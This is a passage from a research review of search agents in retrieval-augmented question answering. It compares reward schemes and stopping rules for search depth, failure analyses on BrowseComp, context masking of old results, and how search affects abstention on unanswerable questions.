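- $0.4/t_c - 0.05$ for every search up to and including $t_c$
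- −0.1 for every search after it
- 0.025 for every search if the model never gets the answer right

The rewards up to $t_c$ add up to $0.4 - 0.05\,t_c$, so the model gets the most reward by stopping at $t_c$, and slightly more if it needs fewer searches to reach it. A quality reward adds any gain in the intermediate answer's F1 over the best earlier F1. A base reward gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0.1 for a well-formed one, and deducts 0.05 for a malformed or repeated search.

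Take the question "In what region of Argentina is the city of Gualeguaychu located?" AutoSearch's first search shows that the city is in the province of Entre Ríos, and its second shows that Entre Ríos is in the region of Mesopotamia, the right answer. Suppose that its intermediate answer after the first search is "Entre Ríos", so that $t_c$ is two. These are the rewards for stopping at different depths:

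| Searches | Efficiency | Quality | Final answer and format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (answers "Entre Ríos") | 0.025 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.20 |

This reward penalizes stopping one search too early by more than 2 points and searching once too often by 0.1. A lucky intermediate guess can still set $t_c$ too low, which is also a weakness of the allowance that Tang and colleagues use.

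An agent can also get this question wrong for reasons other than search depth. *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent with a reward for each step as well as for the answer. In the test by Sun and colleagues, that agent also ran two searches and found the passage on Mesopotamia. But another passage said that Entre Ríos belongs to an economic association called the Center Region, and the agent answered "central region".

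These are the exact match scores and search counts that Sun and colleagues report for the 7B models:

| Dataset | Search-R1: EM | Search-R1: searches | AutoSearch: EM | AutoSearch: searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 47.6 | 1.98 | 47.6 | 1.05 |
| TriviaQA | 63.7 | 1.86 | 65.8 | 1.04 |
| PopQA | 45.7 | 1.95 | 46.3 | 1.09 |
| HotpotQA | 43.7 | 2.65 | 42.7 | 1.34 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 38.7 | 3.15 | 43.6 | 1.58 |
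| Bamboogle | 41.1 | 2.56 | 41.9 | 1.53 |
| Average | 46.8 | 2.36 | 48.0 | 1.27 |

AutoSearch made about half as many searches and scored 1.2 points higher on average. The reduction in searches is much clearer than the gain in accuracy, which comes mostly from 2WikiMultiHopQA. With the 3B models, AutoSearch scored 11 points higher than Search-R1 (44.3 against 32.9) while searching almost as often (1.36 against 1.52), so other parts of the training must explain most of that gain.

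The best test of whether the extra searches did harm is a comparison of the full method with the 3B version trained without the efficiency reward. That version searched 3.28 times per question and scored 43.3, while the full method searched 1.36 times and scored 44.3. The extra searches thus lowered the score by about one point, but the version that searched more scored slightly higher on Natural Questions and Bamboogle.

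### SAAS and the problem of comparing baselines

SAAS, a method from Tang and colleagues, penalizes each unnecessary or redundant search by 0.05. The labels come from eight attempts at each question, four of them without search. If at least two of those four succeed, any search on that question counts as unnecessary. The penalty applies only to attempts with fully correct answers, so the model can't gain by giving a quick wrong answer. It starts only after accuracy has stopped improving, which gives the model time to learn how to search.

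Compared with the same models trained on final answers alone, SAAS cut searches from 2.94 to 0.97 per question for Qwen2.5-7B, and average accuracy fell from 50.2% to 48.7%. With the 3B model, searches fell from 2.26 to 1.13 and accuracy from 46.5% to 45.8%. A GPT-4 judge graded the answers, so these accuracies aren't comparable with the exact match scores above.

The choice of score matters a good deal. Sun and colleagues give the 7B HiPRAG agent 35.9% exact match at 1.39 searches, while Tang and colleagues give it 49.8% at 2.19. Part of the gap probably arises because the agent tends to answer in full sentences. Asked whether two universities are both public, it replied that both were and named them. A human would accept that answer, but exact match scores it as zero. The two teams also report different search counts for Search-R1, 2.36 in one paper and 1.25 in the other. The safest comparisons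 are therefore within one team's runs, especially where only the reward changed.

### Stop-RAG: stop now or continue

In *Stop-RAG*, Park, Cho and Lee (2025) leave the answering model unchanged and train a small separate network to decide after each round of retrieval whether to stop. To produce training data, they run every question for ten rounds and have the model write eight answers from the evidence available at each round. The value of stopping at a round is the average F1 of that round's answers. In the simplest version, the value of continuing is the highest stopping value at any later round of the run.

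Suppose the average F1 after each of four rounds is 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. After the second round, stopping is worth 0.5 and continuing is worth 0.8, so the network should learn to continue, even though the third round makes the answer worse. A rule that looked only one round ahead would stop. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, which favors continuing. Park and colleagues stop when the gap between the values of stopping and continuing passes a threshold tuned on separate questions, which can correct for this bias.

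They compared this network with a fixed ten rounds and with asking the model in its prompt whether to stop. All three used Llama-3.1-8B and kept one passage per round:

| Stopping rule | MuSiQue: EM | Rounds | Recall | 2WikiMultiHopQA: EM | Rounds | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ten rounds | 34.5 | 10.0 | 68.2 | 64.9 | 10.0 | 88.3 |
| Model decides in its prompt | 34.2 | 7.6 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 5.0 | 79.1 |
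| Stop-RAG | 36.8 | 8.6 | 66.5 | 68.2 | 5.1 | 82.6 |

Some of the better evidence that extra rounds can lower accuracy comes from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the fixed schedule found more of the needed evidence than Stop-RAG but scored 3.3 points lower. The extra passages probably got in the way. The other two rules used almost the same number of rounds there, but Stop-RAG scored 3.3 points higher. They differed in which questions got the extra rounds.

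The gain nearly disappeared when Park and colleagues added the same network to CoRAG, an existing system with a model fine-tuned for repeated retrieval. On HotpotQA, the fixed ten rounds scored slightly higher than the network, 55.0 to 54.7. They suggest that training on a fixed number of rounds made CoRAG less sensitive to distractors, which fits the earlier finding that training on useless passages removes most of the harm.

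### Stopping a frozen Search-R1 early

*When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (Luo, 2026) tested how much an existing agent could save by changing only when it stops. The experiment used the 7B Search-R1 model with frozen weights and a limit of four searches. Each time the model was about to search, Luo used a separate prompt to have it answer from the evidence so far, without affecting the run.

In 200 HotpotQA questions, 143 of the 523 searches (27%) came when the model could already give the right answer. In 60 questions, the model had the right answer early and its final answer was also right, so the extra searches were only wasted. In ten others, an earlier answer was right but the final one was wrong. A perfect stopping rule that kept every right answer could have removed 25% of the searches, and a rule that always picked the first right answer would have raised exact match from 46.5%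 to 51.5%. These figures are upper limits because both rules need the reference answers, and the second also benefits from lucky guesses.

A real stopping rule had a much smaller effect. Luo trained a 2B model to judge whether the evidence was sufficient and to list what was missing, then tested it on 800 other questions. It removed 77 of 2,081 searches (3.7%), and exact match fell from 44.9% to 44.3%. It stopped early on 69 questions, and on 27 of these the model couldn't yet give the right answer. Most of those stops didn't affect correctness, often because the full run was wrong too. Six questions went from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. The rule lost one correct answer for about every 13 searches saved, and this doesn't count the computation needed to run the judge.

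Luo's 200 questions provide a second test of searching a fixed number of times. Exact match was 18.5% with no search, then 34.0%, 43.0%, 46.0% and 47.0% with one to four searches. Accuracy was still rising at the four-search limit, though the fourth search added only two correct answers. On Bamboogle, accuracy had declined by the fourth search for the 7B and 14B models but not for the 3B model, so searching four times doesn't always reduce accuracy.

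### Do penalties cause under-searching?

Wu and colleagues call the opposite error under-search, in which a model fails to search when it needs to. The usual objection to penalizing searches is that the model learns to avoid all of them, including the ones that hard questions require.

Penalizing searches can lower accuracy. When Tang and colleagues applied a fixed penalty for searches, the number of searches dropped sharply, accuracy stayed below that of training without a penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. Applying SAAS's more careful penalty from the start of training also lowered the 3B model's accuracy, from 45.8% to 40.9%. Removing AutoSearch's quality reward made the model search less and lowered its F1 on HotpotQA from 50.5 to 43.2.

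Even the full SAAS method loses accuracy where questions have several hops. These are the figures for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Dataset | Final-answer reward: accuracy | Searches | SAAS: accuracy | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three single-fact sets (average) | 56.7 | 2.33 | 56.4 | 0.77 |
| HotpotQA | 57.6 | 3.02 | 53.6 | 0.96 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 49.2 | 3.86 | 45.9 | 1.18 |
| MuSiQue | 25.3 | 3.63 | 22.6 | 1.30 |
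| Bamboogle | 48.8 | 3.10 | 49.6 | 1.02 |

Accuracy held on single-fact questions but fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points on the three large multi-hop sets, although Tang and colleagues describe it as maintained. MuSiQue questions need two to four documents, and an average of 1.3 searches leaves little room to look for them one by one. However, Qwen3-4B with SAAS gained 3.1 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA while losing 3.5 on HotpotQA.

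Other methods have cut searches on hard questions without this loss. In *SIGHT* (2026), a search agent trained to value informative searches reached 32.0% exact match on questions of three or more hops with 2.21 searches, while Search-R1 reached 25.4% with 3.42. The two agents were trained differently throughout, so this comparison doesn't show that fewer searches caused the better answers. *FrugalRAG* nearly halves the number of searches with competitive accuracy by first training a model to explore widely and then training it to search less, much as SAAS does.

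The effect of cutting searches depends largely on which questions they are cut from. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards each search for the information it adds. Its agent averaged 1.3 searches on single-hop questions and 2.4 on multi-hop ones, while a comparable agent averaged 2.0 and 2.3. Its measure of information gain suggests that single-hop questions are the right place to cut, because a second search adds little there. The first search added 1.18 and the second 0.24 on single-hop questions, while the first three added 0.91, 0.68 and 0.31 on multi-hop questions.

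Stopping rules that check the evidence may also be safer than ones that rely on the model's confidence. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) first lists the claims an answer requires, one per hop, and stops only when the passages support all of them. This preserved most of the exact-match score on three multi-hop benchmarks, but the savings were smaller when a model wrote the list of claims than when the benchmark supplied it. Fixed search limits reduce accuracy more on harder tasks. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports that capping long research runs at 20 searches keeps 86% to 92% of an agent's accuracy, so up to a seventh of the correct answers came from searching longer.

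## Records of search agents at work

Answering a research question on the open web can take dozens of searches, far more than most of the experiments above allowed. The evidence on such long runs comes mainly from trajectories, the full records of what an agent wrote, searched for and read while answering one question. When an answer is wrong, a researcher can use the trajectory to see whether the agent failed to find the evidence or found it and failed to use it. To learn whether the agent would have done better with fewer searches or a shorter record, the researcher has to rerun it with those changes.

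### Six agents, one search engine

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, follows six open-weight agents through all 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus. Each agent could take up to 128 turns and had the same two tools, one that returns five snippets per search and one that opens a whole document. On average, each question has 6.1 relevant documents, and human annotators labeled 2.9 of them as answer documents, whose text is enough to derive the answer.

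| Agent | Accuracy | Answer documents found | Median searches | Median final prompt (tokens) | Runs with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 | 52K | 9.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 | 68K | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 | 72K | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 | 66K | 1.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 | 84K | 38.0% |
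| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 | 86K | 12.8% |

Of the six agents, the most accurate searched least and the least accurate searched most. Accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the share of the evidence found within 25 searches (a correlation of 0.99) and had almost no relation to the size of the final prompt (0.16). Six agents are too few to put much weight on either correlation, and the first is unsurprising because an agent needs the documents to answer.

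The scores in the table also depend on the retriever and tools, and a different set might have changed the ranking. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, ran gpt-oss-120b on the same 830 questions with a retriever built for search agents and more flexible tools for reading pages. The model scored 79.4%, more than twice its score in the table, and Tongyi DeepResearch scored 80.7%.

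### Evidence never found, evidence not used

Liu, Zhu and colleagues sort the wrong answers into retrieval gaps, where the agent never retrieved an answer document, and utilization gaps, where it retrieved at least one. Retrieval gaps made up 52% to 64% of the errors for five of the six agents, and 48% for Kimi K2.6. In most retrieval gaps, the agent hadn't found any relevant document. Since all six agents used the same retriever, the differences between them must come from their queries.

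One question asks for the official bird of a state, to be identified from clues such as its population growth and its border with a region of a neighboring country. GLM 5.1 took the border clue to mean that the state was outside the United States, settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the clues that didn't fit, and answered "Himalayan monal" after 38 searches. Kimi K2.6 checked American states one by one and reached the answer, Idaho's mountain bluebird, after 37 searches. On another question, GLM 5.1 identified the author it needed within 37 searches, while Kimi K2.6 made guesses over 90 searches and never identified the author. Of the two models, only GLM 5.1 was right on 109 questions, and only Kimi K2.6 was right on 68.

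To see how much better retrieval could achieve, the researchers gave GPT-4o the documents without any searching. It answered 87.5% of the questions correctly with all the relevant documents and 87.4% with only the answer documents. They take this to mean that extra documents weren't hurting the agents' performance. But the test added only about three documents per question, all of them relevant, so it is weak evidence about the distractors that a real search returns. Some utilization gaps also come from scoring. About a fifth of the Kimi K2.6 answers marked wrong closely resembled the reference and differed mainly in wording or formatting.

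### Searches that add nothing

Between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches, depending on the agent, found no relevant document that the agent didn't already have. This measure exaggerates over-searching because a question has only about six relevant documents. In a run of 30 searches, at most about six can find a new one, and the other 24 count as empty even if they were sensible.

By the fifth search, the agents had collected about half of the evidence they would have by the 25th. By the 25th, the share of runs that had found an answer document was within 4 to 10 points of its final value. Wrong runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as right ones, but their last useful search came only 0.6 to 6.7 searches later on average than in right runs. The rest of the extra searches found nothing new. Liu, Zhu and colleagues call continuing to search rational, because an agent that still lacks the answer cannot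 know that its next search will also fail.

The extra searches clearly hurt one agent, Tongyi DeepResearch. Snippets from old searches filled 85% of its prompt, and 38.0% of its runs ended without an answer, nearly always because the prompt had outgrown the model's context window. Judging from the published error shares, the agent had already retrieved a document containing the answer in nearly four in ten of these runs, or roughly one question in seven overall. Stopping earlier would not have produced a right answer in all of these cases, since the other five agents also did poorly on the questions where Tongyi DeepResearch exceeded its window.

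The estimate that a cap of 20 searches would keep 86% to 92% of each agent's accuracy comes from these same records, since nobody ran the agents with the cap. The researchers counted the runs that ended in a right answer and in which the agent had either retrieved an answer document by its 20th search or never retrieved one. This assumes that an agent stopped early would give the same answer it eventually gave, and they acknowledge that a real cap may reduce accuracy more. Finding one answer document out of three may not be enough, and a right answer reached without any may still have depended on a late search. The method also can't detect a benefit from stopping early, because it leaves out every run in which a late search turned a right answer into a wrong one. By the same estimate, a cap of 40 searches would keep at least 97% of accuracy.

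### Are the long runs just the hard questions?

Because hard questions cause both long runs and wrong answers, Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared different agents on the same question to hold difficulty fixed. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved an answer document and others didn't. Those that did were right 73.8% of the time. The others were right 2.2% of the time, which shows that the agents could almost never answer from memory.

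On questions where agents disagreed about the answer, the ones that got it right had made 14 fewer searches on average, so the difficulty of the question can't be the only reason long runs end badly. But this doesn't show that the extra searches caused the wrong answers. A question can be easy for one agent and hard for another, and an agent whose first queries miss will keep searching because it is failing. The researchers interpret their result the same way, and their figures on repeated queries also support this interpretation. Agents that repeated queries more were less likely to find an answer document, but among agents that had found the same amount of evidence, repetition made no difference to the answer.

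The open-web results are similar but more limited. On 200 questions from BrowseComp, the set of 1,266 hard web-research questions that BrowseComp-Plus draws from, GLM 5.1 was again the most accurate of four agents (64.0%) and made the fewest tool calls (about 65 per question). DeepSeek V4 Pro made 81 calls per question and scored 61.5%.

Comparing different agents can't separate the effect of a long record from the weaknesses of the agent that produced it. A test of the record's effect has to keep the agent and the questions the same and change only what stays in the prompt.

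### Giving up with room to spare

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, did this with large open-weight models. They first ran four models with their full records on three benchmarks: 100 questions from BrowseComp, BrowseComp-Plus, and xbench-DeepSearch, another set of web-research questions. They classified each run by how it ended:

- The agent gives up, saying that it can't solve the problem.
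- It gives an answer, but its last reasoning admits that some clue remains unverified.
- It gives an answer that it believes fits every clue.
- It gives no answer, because it has reached the limit on turns or on the length of the prompt.

A language model did the sorting and agreed with human judges on 98.7% of 300 runs.

On BrowseComp, GLM-4.7 gave up in 38.6% of its runs and gave an uncertain wrong answer in another 19.6%. None of its runs hit a limit, and its context window holds about 200,000 tokens. MiniMax-M2.5 gave up in only 5.2% of its runs but gave an uncertain wrong answer in 48.2%. One question asks who governed a certain state in 2005. The state has the lowest population density in its country, shares its state bird with another state, and has a border of more than 800 km with a neighboring state. The agent noted that Alaska borders no other American state and shares its bird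 with none, but it still named Alaska's governor and suggested that the question might contain errors. The right answer was the governor of Arunachal Pradesh, in India.

Xia and colleagues call giving up and uncertain wrong answers "inconclusive search failures". These became more common as runs grew longer, whereas confident mistakes tended to come early. Hard questions could again explain this pattern, but inconclusive endings were common among failed runs even on questions that the same model usually got right. A language model also judged at every step whether the agent was struggling. Longer runs and runs with more struggling each ended inconclusively more often, even when the other factor was similar. This second check is weaker evidence because hard questions would also cause struggling.

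The researchers told the agents to continue, up to twice per run, in case they were stopping too soon. The share of inconclusive failures on BrowseComp fell only slightly, from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7 and from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen3.5-397B.

### Clearing out old results

Changing what the agents kept in their prompts had a much larger effect. These are the results for GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, averaged over five runs:

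| What stays in the prompt | Accuracy | Tool calls | Inconclusive failures | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 33.8% | 27.7 | 58.2% | 0.0% |
| Only the latest result, once the prompt reaches 32K tokens | 46.0% | 46.3 | 33.6% | 10.2% |
| Results from the last three turns | 42.0% | 50.3 | 39.0% | 5.8% |
| A summary, rewritten each time the prompt reaches 32K tokens | 49.0% | 62.8 | 1.4% | 41.6% |
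| Summaries from sub-agents that do the searching | 44.0% | 65.8 | 3.8% | 42.6% |

Every method raised accuracy and made the agent search far more. With a summary, accuracy rose from 33.8% to 49.0% and tool calls rose from 27.7 to 62.8. Confident wrong answers, the remainder of each row, stayed at 8.0% of runs. The whole gain therefore came from runs that had previously ended inconclusively. Most of those still failed, but now by reaching the limit of 100 turns.

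These agents did better when they searched twice as much, provided that old results didn't accumulate in their prompts. This is evidence against the idea that each additional search makes an agent worse. The harm seems to come from keeping the results rather than from searching. A high search count therefore doesn't necessarily indicate harm, and a low one may mean that a crowded prompt made the agent stop too early.

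The agent had a cleaner prompt and also searched more, so either change could have raised its score. Instructing the agent to keep searching failed, which suggests that it couldn't search more without the cleaner prompt. The two effects are easier to separate on BrowseComp-Plus, where deleting old results raised GLM-4.7's score from 65.6% to 77.2% with only five more tool calls per question (20.6 against 15.5). Some of that gain came from preventing context window overflow, which had affected 7.6% of runs.

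Searching more also brings diminishing returns. With its full record, Qwen3.5-397B made 21.7 calls on BrowseComp and scored 35.0%. When it summarized the record at 64K tokens, it made 41.7 calls and scored 45.0%. Summarizing at 32K raised the calls to 57.7 but the score only to 46.6%, a gain well within the variation between runs.

The table also suggests a reason why agents give up. The second and third methods delete search results but keep the agent's own reasoning, including its remarks about failed attempts, and a third or more of those runs still ended inconclusively. Summarizing replaces the reasoning as well, and almost none of those runs ended inconclusively. This would fit Xia and colleagues' argument that traces of failure build up until the agent abandons the search. But the methods also leave prompts of different lengths, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing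 the reasoning.

*ClueFlow* (2026) found a similar gain by changing only how one model fine-tuned for search handled its record. Deleting old material at 64K tokens raised the model's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 28.55% to 41.81%. The best method varies with the model and the benchmark. *Rufus-Air* (2026) compared 12 strategies and got the best results with a scratchpad, where the agent notes its findings, hypotheses and open questions after each round while the prompt keeps only the current step. Xia and colleagues found that sub-agents worked best for Qwen3.5-397B, which scored 54.0% on BrowseComp with them, but not for GLM-4.7.

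A system can therefore search after every reasoning step and still avoid part of the damage if it drops old passages as it goes, as the search loop in the chemistry tests did.

### When masking removes something the agent needed

Zhang and colleagues studied the simplest version of this, which they call masking. They replace every search result or page older than five turns with a short placeholder that records which tool the agent called and with what query. The agent's reasoning stays, and it can reopen any page it has seen. They tried this on models from 4 to 284 billion parameters. All but the last row are on BrowseComp-Plus:

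| Model | Retriever | Accuracy, full record | Accuracy, masked | Extra tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | BM25 | 23.6% | 29.9% | 48.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | AgentIR | 62.9% | 74.6% | 53.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AgentIR | 80.5% | 84.3% | 57.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | AgentIR | 79.4% | 79.5% | 68.7 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | AgentIR | 80.7% | 79.6% | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, on GAIA | Live web | 72.8% | 68.0% | 0.0 |

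AgentIR is the retriever built for search agents, and GAIA is a set of general assistant tasks. The researchers attribute the pattern to how well the retriever and model match. With a weak retriever, the record contains little useful evidence, so masking the rest helps little. A middling model with a strong retriever gains most, because the evidence is there but the model can't pick it out of the noise. A strong model already ignores the noise, and masking may remove something it would have used.

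The evidence that masking doesn't help strong models is better than the evidence that it hurts them. The 4.8-point loss on GAIA is five questions out of 103, and Tongyi DeepResearch's loss is about nine out of 830. On xbench-DeepSearch, gpt-oss-120b gained 8 points with masking. A better sign of harm is that on BrowseComp-Plus, masking made about as many of gpt-oss-120b's right answers wrong as it made wrong answers right, whereas for Qwen3.5-35B it corrected three answers for every one it made wrong. Some of these changes would occur without masking, because the models' answers were randomly sampled and can differ between identical runs.

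In one example, gpt-oss-120b had to find the month in which a Kenyan singer's marriage ended. With the full record, it opened an interview in which the singer said that the relationship had ended in June 2023 and that he had announced it in August, and it correctly answered "June 2023". With masking, a snippet of the same interview appeared on the third turn, but the agent didn't open the interview, and the snippet was later removed from its prompt. By the end, only a news report of the August announcement was left, and the agent answered "August 2023" with a stated confidence of 97%.

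Masking helped in another trace, where Qwen3.5-9B had to name the guitarist who formed a certain band at school in the 1970s. With its full record, the model settled on a Moroccan group, Nass el Ghiwane, and gave a wrong name after 24 rounds. With masking, it kept trying other bands and found the right one, Sankomota from Lesotho, on round 32.

The researchers also measured how three of the models distributed their attention at the start of each new piece of reasoning. Search results and pages made up over 85% of the text but received 25.6% of the attention, while the models' own earlier reasoning received 53.7%. The most recent result received about 10%, and a result two turns back received 1.7%. Although each old result was nearly ignored, the old results together still took roughly 15% of the attention, which is the kind of loss expected under the theory of diluted attention.

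### Searching again for what isn't there

*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) includes a short trace of an agent stuck on a failed search. The question required going from NBC to CBS and then to a date. An agent called ReasonRAG got the middle step wrong and searched for NBC instead of CBS. It ran the same useless search four times and then made up an answer. PRO-Step trains an agent with a second model that judges each step on its logic and on whether the retrieved text supports it, and repeating a failed search counts as a bad step. The agent trained this way detected the mistake, changed its query and reached the date.

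This is one example, and the developers chose it to show off their method. They also report exact-match scores for questions where the first search missed the needed passage and a later one found it. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Search-R1 scored 49.0% when the second search found the passage, 42.6% when the third did, 38.7% for the fourth and 34.6% for later ones. Their own agent's score also fell, from 53.1% to 45.5% over the first three of these groups. Failed searches in the record might make the passage harder to use, but questions that need more searches are probably harder anyway.

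Smaller agents often repeat searches. *Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces* (2026) counts two queries as near-duplicates if they share at least 80% of their combined terms. On BrowseComp, 27.6% of a 4B agent's searches were near-duplicates, as were 23.7% of a 9B agent's. Further training on questions about long documents lowered these shares to 25.2% and 18.1%, and the 9B agent then opened nearly twice as many pages. So agents probably repeat some searches because they read their own records badly.

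Shortening the record can also cause repetition if it deletes the fact that a search has failed. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents continue from a shortened record, including ones written by Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, the earlier run had already ruled out a certain article. Three of the shortened records noted this and directed agents elsewhere, but eight left the article open, and the runs that used up their budget without finishing came from records of that kind. In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol explicitly dismissed the lead that mattered in its record, and no agent that continued from any of the three models' records searched for it. *CompAct-Bench* attributes that failure to how much of the history the agent still needed, not to the history's length. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent that can't find a fact in a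 long prompt from one that has lost its own earlier reasoning. Deleting text can fix the first problem while causing the second.

### The strongest current models

The newest models have much less trouble finding information in long prompts. According to the programmer Simon Willison, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's test of finding eight planted items in texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% on texts of up to a million. But search agents can also fail for other reasons. Those that gave up on BrowseComp had plenty of room left for more text, and often there was nothing useful in their prompts to find.

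The leading models also do far better on web research than the ones in these studies. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 84.3% as a single agent and 88.5% with several agents. The single-agent score already includes compaction, which shortens the record, so it doesn't measure how keeping the full record would have affected performance. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the later Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8% on agentic search. Clearing the record has become ordinary practice in testing. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centered models, uses a policy from DeepSeek-V3.2 for its largest model's BrowseComp runs, deleting all earlier tool calls and results when the prompt reaches 95,000 tokens.

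If the trend that Zhang and colleagues found holds for models this accurate, masking would bring small gains, but they didn't test closed models. Xia and colleagues didn't either, because their classification depends on reasoning that providers usually hide. It is therefore still unknown how often the strongest closed models give up early, and whether a full record makes them do so.

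## Unanswerable questions: when searching produces false answers

Nearly every question in the experiments so far had an answer, so an agent that kept searching had something to find. People also ask questions that have no answer, or that can't be answered from the available documents. The right response to these is abstention, or declining to give a definite answer, for example by admitting that nobody knows, correcting a false assumption or asking what the user meant. A hallucination here is a definite answer that the evidence does not support. This includes lucky guesses, although most of the scores below count only wrong answers as errors. Most of the experiments compare a model that can search with the same model answering from memory.

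### Questions with and without answers

Xie and colleagues built a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. They matched the two halves for topic and length, so a model can't tell them apart by style.

| Why it has no answer | Questions in both halves | Unanswerable example | Answerable counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 292 | "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" | "Where was the last world cup held?" |
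| False premise | 384 | "How many eggs do tigers lay?" | "How many cubs does a tiger give birth to?" |
| Underspecified | 512 | "What is the capital of Georgia?" | "What is the capital of the country of Georgia?" |

Nine models answered every question both from memory and with a tool that returned three short Wikipedia passages per search. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses and agreed with a human annotator on 84 of 100 responses to unanswerable questions.

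Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered the rate of correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. The 24.0% and 12.8% that Xie and colleagues give for these changes are relative figures. In percentage points, accuracy rose by 13.3 and correct abstention fell by 7.0.

One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of the drop in abstention. It abstained on 60.8% of the unanswerable questions without search and 27.5% with it, while the average for the other eight models fell from 52.7% to 50.2%. For those eight, search made almost no difference on questions with unknown answers and lowered abstention by about four points on each of the other two kinds. They did poorly on underspecified questions even without search, abstaining on only 27% of them. The 54.7% given as the no-search average also seems to be a mistake, because the nine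 models' scores average 53.6%.

In one example, GPT-4o-mini was asked to list two dragons that a cotton rat can eat. Without searching, it replied that dragons are mythical. After one search, it named the Australian and Chinese water dragons, two lizards that eat small rodents. The retrieved passages shared words with the question, and the model reversed the question to fit them, answering which dragons can eat a cotton rat.

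Search still raised overall correctness, from about 55% to 58%, on a set where half the questions have no answer. Based on these averages, searching raises overall correctness as long as fewer than 66% of the questions are unanswerable, or 84% if Hermes3-3B is left out. Few products get that many unanswerable questions. But this calculation gives false answers and missed answers equal weight. If each lost correct abstention counts five times as much as each gained correct answer, the 66% threshold drops to 28%.

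### More searches, other sources and longer conversations

Xie and colleagues also varied the search depth by capping o4-mini, which used its built-in search tool, at between 0 and 19 searches. Overall correctness was 57.40% with no search, 59.85% with a cap of one, 60.85% with three and 60.05% with nineteen. Accuracy on answerable questions peaked at around seven searches, while abstention fell from 52.3% to 46.3% over the whole range. Overall correctness dropped by less than a point after its peak, or about ten questions, so the stronger objection to the later searches is their cost.

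The source of the text mattered too. These are averages for six of the models, which abstained on 52.5% of the unanswerable questions without search:

| Source | Answer accuracy | Abstention | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Wikipedia | 71.4 | 50.2 | 733 |
| Wikipedia from 2018 | 71.1 | 47.9 | 900 |
| General web text, Wikipedia removed | 70.1 | 50.1 | 2,607 |
| Live web search | 72.3 | 46.5 | 902 |

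The noisy web text made correct answers 3.6 times as expensive but didn't change how often models declined to answer. Live web search reduced abstention the most, probably because the web has something resembling an answer to almost any question.

To find out what kind of text leads models to abstain, Xie and colleagues had a language model label each retrieved passage as negative evidence if it gave a reason not to answer, such as a statement that the matter is unresolved. When none of the passages were negative, the six models abstained on 16% to 20% of the unanswerable questions. When all of them were, the models abstained on 89% to 99%. Only 13% to 22% of the passages retrieved for unanswerable questions were negative, since documents mostly record what people know.

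This large difference overstates the effect of the passages. Xie and colleagues describe the other passages as supporting an answer, but their labels only separate negative evidence from everything else, so that group also includes irrelevant passages. The comparison is also between different questions. When a problem is famously unsolved, there are often articles that say so, and models probably also recognize it from memory.

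Earlier turns in a conversation also affected how often GPT-4o-mini, the only model in this test, abstained. Xie and colleagues kept the last question fixed and put up to nine turns before it. When the earlier questions all had answers, the model abstained less as the conversation grew. When none of them did, abstention held steady or rose slightly. Xie and colleagues call this a snowball effect, because the model carries its earlier habits of searching and answering into the next turn. Cost per correct answer rose in every case, which is partly to be expected when earlier turns stay in the prompt.

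### Tokens per correct answer

The cost figures use a measure called tokens per correct answer (TPC). For question q, let $g_q$ be the tokens the model writes, $x_q$ the tokens it reads and $s_q$ the number of searches. Then

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q \left(g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,s_q\right)}{\text{number of correct responses}},$$

where a correct abstention counts as a correct response.

Suppose a model answers four questions from memory, reading 40 tokens and writing 100 for each. If a token read counts as a quarter of a token written, each question comes to 110 and the total is 440. With two correct responses, TPC is 440 / 2 = 220. If the model instead searches once per question, it reads 440 tokens and still writes 100, and the search adds 500. Each question then comes to 100 + 110 + 500 = 710, and the total is 2,840. With three correct responses, TPC is about 947.

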